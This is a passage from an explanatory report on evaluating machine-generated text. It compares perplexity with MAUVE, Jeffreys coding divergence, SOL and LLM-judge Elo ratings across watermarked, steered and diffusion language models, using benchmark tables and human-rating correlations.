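| SynthID | 6.68 | −0.002 |
| k-SemStamp | 8.00 | +0.088 |
| DEW, weaker | 8.94 | −0.046 |
| SIR | 9.79 | −0.261 |
| DEW, stronger | 9.85 | −0.108 |
| KGW | 10.46 | −0.113 |
| ATW | 11.10 | −0.048 |

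Across all 12 settings, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.66, so perplexity gives some information about the judge's preferences. However, ATW has the worst perplexity but a preference score close to the weaker DEW's. SIR has a better perplexity than ATW but by far the worst preference score.

ATW's design may explain part of this. It marks only the positions where many tokens would fit, and an unusual choice there adds to the loss but may not bother a reader. ATW also ran with a penalty on repeated words, which could have raised its perplexity even without the mark.

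Small differences in perplexity were a poor guide to preference. Schäfer and colleagues replaced their watermark's table of token vectors in two other generators. With Gemma-7B, perplexity rose by 1.5% and the preference score improved from −0.051 to +0.012. With Falcon-7B, perplexity fell by 1.5% and the preference score dropped from −0.021 to −0.065. The changes in perplexity were about as large as the variation between runs.

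### When steering lowers perplexity

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal state. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, tested whether steering towards a trait such as formality could serve as a watermark. Pletenev computed each vector by averaging the difference between a model's internal states on contrasting texts, such as formal and informal ones. Steering strength is the vector's length as a fraction of the internal state's length, so 0.4 means the vector is 40% as long.

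Each version of the model answered 200 prompts three times, with up to 150 tokens per answer. The table gives the perplexity of the steered text divided by that of the unsteered text, for Qwen3-1.7B and two of the directions. The unsteered model scored both sets of text.

| Strength | Formality: ratio | Formality: distortion | Complexity: ratio | Complexity: distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
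| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | too degenerate to score | | 2.37 | 0.86 |

Most of the ratios are below 1, but lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better text. Pletenev attributes the low ratios to steering making the output more uniform and generic, with more of the phrasing that the model was already likely to produce. The split into entropy and KL divergence supports this. A lower score under the original model means that the entropy fell by more than the divergence rose, apart from a small correction for the least likely tokens, which the sampler left out.

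A one-sided measure of damage, which counts only increases, would treat these settings as free. Pletenev therefore uses a two-sided distortion:

d = |ln(steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity)|

For a ratio of 0.72, the logarithm is −0.33, so the distortion d is 0.33. A ratio of 1.39 gives the same distortion, because 1.39 is 1 divided by 0.72. The measure is zero only when the two perplexities are equal, and it grows as the ratio moves away from 1 in either direction. It also fits another of Pletenev's results, that steered text became easier for a classifier to recognise even as its perplexity fell.

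Two-sided distortion still depends only on perplexity, so increases in some texts can cancel decreases in others. Steering for formality at a strength of 0.6 gives a distortion of only 0.14, less than half the value at 0.4, although about one answer in ten had collapsed into a loop, including one that repeated variations on "singular and singularly". Suppose the unsteered text averages 2.0 nats per token. If steering raises nine texts in ten to 2.35 nats and turns the tenth into a loop at 0.2, the average is 2.135 nats and the perplexity ratio is 1.14. Without the loop, the ratio would be 1.42.

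One possible cause was that the scoring model was also the model being steered. Pletenev rescored the texts with Llama-3.1-8B, which gave this setting a ratio of 1.13 instead of 1.15, so changing the reference model made almost no difference. A separate rule for collapse solved the problem by excluding any setting where more than 5% of the answers are empty or have fewer than half of their four-word phrases unique.

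### When a difference is informative

A rise in perplexity is most informative when researchers vary only the strength of one change that pushes the model away from its most likely tokens. In the two DEW rows, for example, the stronger setting had 10% higher perplexity and a lower preference score (−0.108, compared with −0.046 for the weaker setting).

Park and colleagues found similar results when they tested watermarks on tasks with reference answers, using separate summarization and translation models. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many phrases a translation shares with a human one. Unmarked translations scored 25.2, while those with a watermark called MPAC scored 21.5 at a bonus of 2 and 16.8 at a bonus of 3. On ordinary text, MPAC at a bonus of 3 also had noticeably higher perplexity than BiMark and the watermark Park and colleagues designed, which both keep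 the average token probabilities unchanged. Those two scored about 23.2 on translation, above MPAC but below unmarked text.

Perplexity is much less reliable for comparing watermarks that work in different ways, as ATW and SIR show. An unchanged score doesn't mean the model is unchanged, because a watermark's effects can cancel out on average, and low scores from looping texts can hide damage to the other texts. Evaluators should at least check for repetition before treating a fall in perplexity as an improvement.

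Steering is also harder to evaluate because it is meant to change the style, and formal prose may be easier or harder to predict than casual prose even when both are well written. A fairer baseline would be the text the original model writes when prompted for a formal style. Suppose the ordinary answers have a perplexity of 10, the prompted formal answers 7.5 and the steered answers 7.2. The steered text has a distortion of 0.33 against the ordinary answers but only 0.04 against the formal ones, so most of the difference comes from the intended style.

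## Other measures and how they rank the same models

Most proposed alternatives to generative perplexity compare a set of generated texts with a set of human texts. If a generator keeps writing the same page, or omits some kinds of text, such as recipes, its set will differ from the human one even when every page is fluent. The main exception is LLM judges, which compare individual texts.

### MAUVE

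MAUVE, which dates from 2021, is the most popular of these measures. Its score has a maximum of 1, which means that the two sets match. Kornhardt and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Run every text through a fixed language model, usually GPT-2 Large, and keep the model's internal state at the last token. This is a list of 1,280 numbers.
2. Pool the human and generated texts and group similar states into clusters.
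3. Work out what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts fall into each cluster. This gives two histograms.
4. Mix the two histograms, measure the KL divergence of each one from the mixture, and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c × divergence).
5. Repeat step 4 for many mixtures, plot each pair of numbers as a point on a curve, and take the area under the curve.

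Suppose human texts split 50/50 between two clusters and generated texts split 90/10, so an equal mixture splits 70/30. The divergence from the mixture is 0.116 nats for the generated texts and 0.087 for the human texts. With c at 5, the value Franca and Tong use, these become 0.56 and 0.65, and the pair is one point on the curve. If the two histograms were identical, every mixture would give 1 and 1.

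MAUVE scores depend on the number of texts used. Franca and Tong found that every trained generator scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, because fewer texts means fewer clusters, so dissimilar texts are grouped together. On OpenWebText, using 128 texts instead of 1,024 shrank the gap between the best and worst generator from 0.62 to 0.36 and moved Duo from eighth place to fourth. Kornhardt and colleagues tested one diffusion model with the usual ratio of one cluster for every ten texts, and its score had still not settled at 5,000 texts. MAUVE scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of texts and clusters.

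The other weakness comes from step 1. The state at the last token mostly reflects the end of the text, although in principle it reflects the whole text. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced ten tokens in texts of up to 256 tokens and used a simpler distance than MAUVE to compare the last-token states. The distance was 0.97 for clean texts, 2.55 when the replaced tokens were at the beginning and 23.92 when they were at the end. MAUVE uses the same states, and random tokens at the start of a text had little effect on it either.

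Trimming the ends of texts can change how real models compare on MAUVE. ELF-M and ELF-L, two sizes of the same model, had MAUVE scores 0.168 apart. When Kornhardt and colleagues cut the last eight tokens from every human and generated text, the gap fell to 0.024. The cut reduced the share of ELF-L's texts ending in a full stop from 54.1% to 2.7%.

Averaging the states over all tokens removes the dependence on position but makes the score drop too fast. When the researchers inserted a stray marker for every tenth word, this version of MAUVE fell from 0.97 to 0.06. With a marker for every word it was 0.01, so the score barely differed between moderate and severe damage.

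### Jeffreys coding divergence

Franca and Tong designed Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD) to work without a neural network. It relies on the fact that a compressor fitted to one kind of text needs more bits to store another kind.

1. Fit one compressor to 512 human texts and another to 512 generated texts, then freeze both so that they can't adapt during the test.
2. Compress 512 other human texts with each. The extra bits per byte that the generated-text compressor needs are the coverage gap, which is large when people write things the generator doesn't.
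3. Compress 512 other generated texts with each. The extra bits that the human-text compressor needs are the fidelity gap, which is large when the generator writes things people don't.
4. Average the two gaps.

The gaps are rough estimates of the two directions of KL divergence, and generative perplexity contains only the fidelity direction. The coverage direction matters for ELF-M, which has a fidelity gap of 0.050 bits per byte but a coverage gap of 0.181, so its texts resemble human ones without covering their full range. Plaid has a fidelity gap of 0.075 and a coverage gap of 0.085.

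JCD's main limitation is its short context. The compressor predicts each bit from at most the previous 20 bits, or about two and a half characters. It can learn spelling and common letter sequences, but shuffling the paragraphs of a page would hardly change the result. A longer context wouldn't help much, because 20 bits already allow about a million contexts, many of which never occur in 512 texts.

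### SOL

SOL stands for "sliced optimal transport for language". It is the measure that got sharply worse when Kornhardt and colleagues replaced human pages with copies of a single page. It keeps the internal state at every token, so each text becomes a cloud of up to 1,024 points. Optimal transport measures the difference between two collections by the least movement that turns one into the other. Calculating this directly for two collections of clouds is expensive, so SOL reduces each text to a single number many times over:

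1. Pick a random direction, record how far along it each point in a text's cloud lies, and sort these values.
2. Combine the sorted values into one number using random weights. Equal weights would give only the cloud's average position, while unequal weights also capture its spread and shape.
3. Sort the numbers for the human texts and those for the generated texts, and average the squared differences between numbers in the same place.
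4. Repeat with many directions and weights, average the results, take the square root and rescale it.

If three human texts have the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and three generated texts have 1, 3 and 8, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 9, and their average is 3.33.

A lower SOL is better. In theory SOL is zero only when the two sets are identical, but two different samples of real OpenWebText pages score about 2.1 under the recommended settings. Processing 5,000 texts on one graphics card takes 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large or 376 seconds with Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison then takes 1 to 19 seconds.

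SOL's results depend heavily on which model supplies the internal states. Models that read left to right, such as GPT-2 Large, make SOL more sensitive to changes at the start of a text, because every later state depends on the early tokens. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream because its states draw on the text on both sides of a token. Models built for text search did badly, with shuffling 1% of the words raising the squared distance by only 2–6% for three of them, compared with 46% for GPT-2 Large.

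A high SOL also doesn't show what is wrong. Starting from an even mix of world and sports news, the researchers removed the sports articles in one test and added business and science articles in another, and SOL rose in both tests.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge compares two texts. In Franca and Tong's version, the judge received two anonymous full-length texts, assessed them for readability, coherence, naturalness and overall quality, and answered that the first was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were bad. It judged every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour whichever text comes first.

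The researchers turned 16,560 such matches into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every generator starts at 1500, and the expected result for generator i against generator j is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where R is a rating. After each match, a rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual result and the expected one, with a tie counting as half a win. Under Nemotron, a model with 550 billion parameters, human pages ended at 2553 and Plaid, the best generator, at 2026. That gap means a human page would beat a Plaid page about 95% of the time.

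The choice of judge affects how clearly the comparisons separate the generators. Nemotron called a tie in 22% of comparisons, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano in 58%, and MiniMax-M3 in 93%, nearly always because it judged both texts bad. With so many ties, MiniMax-M3's ratings for the generators ran only from 1469 to 1532.

Even a perfect judge would miss collapse, as any score of single texts does.

### Sixteen generators on six measures

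Franca and Tong compared 1,024 texts from each system with 1,024 human texts, using MAUVE, JCD and four other measures of the distance between two sets:

- Gradient moment calculates how GPT-2's parameters would have to change to predict each set better, and compares the average changes.
- Energy distance, which also appeared in the test of CoBit-M and ELF-B, uses hand-designed features.
- Fréchet distance fits a bell curve in many dimensions to GPT-2 Large's states for each set and compares the two curves.
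- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the strings of three to five characters that the texts contain.

They ranked the 16 generators on each measure and averaged the six ranks. The table shows the OpenWebText results. Lower is better for perplexity and mean rank, and higher is better for the two ratings. RePlaid is an updated version of Plaid, and SDTT is a discrete diffusion model. The last four generators are the untrained ones that write nonsense.

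| Text | Perplexity | Mean rank, six measures | Nemotron rating | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 17.1 | | 2553 | 1555 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 2.58 | 1681 | 1511 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 2.83 | 1513 | 1495 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 4.00 | 2026 | 1594 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.08 | 1505 | 1406 |
| LangFlow | 37.0 | 5.17 | 1527 | 1552 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 5.33 | 1477 | 1349 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.67 | 1817 | 1628 |
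| Duo | 90.8 | 6.00 | 1447 | 1451 |
| SDTT | 54.4 | 8.33 | 1548 | 1528 |
| FLM | 62.8 | 10.17 | 1495 | 1502 |
| FMLM | 45.1 | 11.50 | 1565 | 1470 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 12.00 | 1691 | 1459 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 13.17 | 727 | |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 13.50 | 1294 | |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 15.08 | 679 | |
| Independent draws | 99.9 | 15.58 | 709 | |

CoBit-M has the lowest perplexity of the trained models and the worst mean rank. The autoregressive model is fourth on perplexity and first on mean rank, and RePlaid goes from ninth to second. Across the 12 trained models, the rank correlation between perplexity and mean rank is about −0.13, or about +0.14 without CoBit-M, so perplexity gives almost no information about mean rank.

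The mean rank is a rough summary because no model leads on every measure. The autoregressive model leads on MAUVE, Plaid on gradient moment and JCD, LangFlow on energy distance, and RePlaid on the other two. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. The six best Fréchet distances lie between 368.8 and 372.2, a range of less than 1%, but are still ranked first to sixth.

Three of the six measures also depend on GPT-2 models. Franca and Tong tested how much the choice of model matters by combining four distance formulas with five models for representing the texts. With the same model, the formulas ranked the generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97. Changing the model moved ELF-M from second place to ninth. MAUVE and Fréchet distance are therefore partly redundant when a paper computes both on the same GPT-2 Large states.

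### How the measures treat nonsense

Periodic, which always writes the same list of common words, scored badly on every measure. Its coverage gap under JCD is 5.94 bits per byte, compared with at most 0.48 for any trained model. None of the four nonsense generators scored above 0.010 on MAUVE for OpenWebText, where the worst trained model scored 0.307.

Franca and Tong's results contain exceptions to their conclusion that the distributional measures uniformly reject the four generators. Mirror, which fills half a text with random common words and then copies that half, beats FMLM and CoBit-M on maximum mean discrepancy and ranks third out of 13 on that measure on LM1B. Mirror and Phrase bank also beat CoBit-M on Fréchet distance, and Mirror's JCD of 0.479 is only slightly worse than CoBit-M's 0.456. MAUVE barely separates the nonsense generators from the trained models on LM1B, where the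 generators score 0.004 and LangFlow scores 0.009. Averaging the ranks still puts all four generators last on both datasets, though the margin between CoBit-M and Mirror is small on OpenWebText.

Three of the four judges rated all the nonsense generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, ranked independent draws third. Nemotron ranked Periodic last because a list of common words is bad writing. It compared texts two at a time, so it could not detect that all of Periodic's texts were the same.

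### SOL on OpenWebText

Kornhardt and colleagues compared 5,000 texts from each system with 5,000 human texts, using Dream for the internal states. These are some of their results:

| Text | Perplexity | SOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| Soft-Masked, with revision | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Autoregressive model | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| BD3-LM, blocks of 4 tokens | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| LangFlow | 36.9 | 30.5 |
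| vMF | 56.3 | 30.6 |
| Duo | 76.9 | 32.6 |
| ELF-B | 21.9 | 32.9 |
| MDLM, exact sampling | 59.4 | 36.4 |
| MDLM, original code | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| FLM | 63.1 | 48.4 |

Soft-Masked is a masked diffusion model, and with the sampler in the table it can erase tokens and fill them in again. It scores better than the autoregressive model on both measures. BD3-LM generates blocks of tokens from left to right, using diffusion within each block. vMF is a continuous model.

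Perplexity and SOL often disagree. ELF-B has less than a third of Duo's perplexity but a slightly worse SOL, and LangFlow has a much lower perplexity than vMF but almost the same SOL. The two MDLM rows show the effect of 32-bit rounding during sampling. The original code, which rounds this way, lowers perplexity by 28% but produces texts that are further from human writing as measured by SOL.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.8, MDLM had a perplexity of 14.2, about the same as human text, and a SOL of 42.1. At a temperature of 1, its perplexity was 59.2 and its SOL was 36.3. All three diffusion models in this test had their best SOL at a temperature of 1 but their lowest perplexity at 0.7, the lowest setting.

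The results broadly agree with Franca and Tong's mean ranks. Of the systems in both benchmarks, the autoregressive model does best and the flow models FLM and FMLM do worst, but the order in between differs. This may be partly because the generated texts differ, since MDLM's perplexity is 59.4 in one benchmark and 110.5 in the other.

### Agreement with human readers

Franca and Tong asked nine people to compare the first 35 words of two texts and pick the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skip the pair. The texts came from the 12 trained models and from human writing. After the researchers removed four flagged answers, 300 comparisons remained. The ratings are in the last column of the OpenWebText table, and their rank correlation with Nemotron's scores is 0.67.

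Franca and Tong treat this as support for using Nemotron as a stand-in for human readers, but the same test also supports perplexity. Their published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.66 between perplexity and the human ratings of the 12 trained models, but only about 0.20 for the mean rank on the six distributional measures.

The low figure for the distributional measures is unsurprising, because a person reading two short openings can't tell whether a generator's texts are all alike. Each system also appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Human text came third, behind ELF-M and Plaid, which suggests that 35 words are too few to show most of the faults in machine-written text. Franca and Tong recommend reading the results as broad tiers.

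MAUVE's developers collected an older set of human ratings for the four sizes of GPT-2, each sampled once from its full vocabulary and once with nucleus sampling, making eight systems. People compared continuations of web texts and chose which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. The developers' overview page, *MAUVE*, reports that the measure agrees with these judgements better than earlier measures do.

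Kornhardt and colleagues used the same ratings to test SOL. They generated new texts from the eight systems because the published archive was incomplete, and dropped answers that took 25 seconds or less, which left 1,698 of 3,240. They repeated the generation five times and report a worst-case correlation, which is the lowest value obtained by shifting each system's average score up or down by one standard deviation. The table shows their results for 256-token texts, the longest that raters saw, next to the original results from 2021.

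| Criterion | Perplexity, 2021 | MAUVE, 2021 | MAUVE, new texts | SOL with GPT-2 Large | SOL with Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Interesting | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Sensible | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The first two columns are ordinary correlations on the original texts and the other three are worst cases on new texts, so figures are directly comparable only within each group. In 2021, perplexity did worse than MAUVE on all three criteria but was still useful, and it did better than Self-BLEU, which had correlations between 0.41 and 0.60.

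With only eight systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by at least 0.024. The gap between SOL and MAUVE on "human-like", both with GPT-2 Large, could come from three such swaps or fewer at 256 tokens and from a single swap at 1,024 tokens. The 2021 ratings also cover only autoregressive models from one family, so they offer limited evidence about how well any measure ranks diffusion models. The raters in the original study did not read the new texts that Kornhardt and colleagues scored.

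### What researchers recommend reporting

Franca and Tong recommend a two-part profile. The first part rates the quality of single texts with a judge such as Nemotron, and reports unigram and position-wise entropy alongside the ratings to catch repetition and collapse. The second compares the generated set with human text using gradient moment, MAUVE and energy distance, with JCD as a check that needs no neural network. They also want papers to show results at several numbers of sampling steps, and to test any new measure on nonsense generators, which the measure should rank last.

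For SOL, Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream, 5,000 generated texts and 5,000 human texts, and 8,192 random directions and sets of weights. They prepare the human texts in the same way as each generator's training data. For example, ELF uses a different tokenizer from the other models, so they compare ELF's output with human text that went through the same tokenizer.

Pynadath and colleagues suggest keeping perplexity but reporting it as a generative frontier. This requires only extra samples at other temperatures, so it adds little work to what most papers already do.

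*Continuous diffusion language models* discusses this proposal and Franca and Tong's, and calls evaluation a common weakness of papers in the field. It interprets Franca and Tong as arguing that perplexity should not be used even when entropies are matched.

Franca and Tong's strongest evidence for dropping perplexity is Periodic, which would look better on a frontier plot than any trained model at ordinary entropies. In favor of judges, they argue that perplexity substitutes a model for a human reader and probability for quality, while a judge makes only the first substitution.

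The case for using a judge model instead of perplexity is weaker for ordinary trained models, because perplexity and the judge Nemotron rank the 12 models almost identically and agree with the human ratings about equally well. A judge is clearly better at rejecting nonsense, which matters most if developers start to optimize for the score. But judges are also much larger than GPT-2 Large, and the results depend heavily on which judge a paper uses.

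Pynadath and colleagues' criticism of evaluating models at a single setting also applies to Franca and Tong's benchmark, which ran each model at its default sampler settings. MDLM's SOL ranged from 36.3 to 62.8 over temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3, so a ranking by a distributional measure can also depend on the temperature. One could combine the two proposals by sweeping the temperature and plotting a distributional measure such as SOL instead of perplexity, as Kornhardt and colleagues already did for three models in their temperature test.

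Distributional measures can also depend on a reference model. MAUVE usually relies on GPT-2 Large, as *Continuous diffusion language models* warns, and SOL needs a model's internal states. Three of the six measures in Franca and Tong's benchmark (JCD, energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy) don't use a language model's states or gradients, but they compare only short strings of characters or a fixed list of features.
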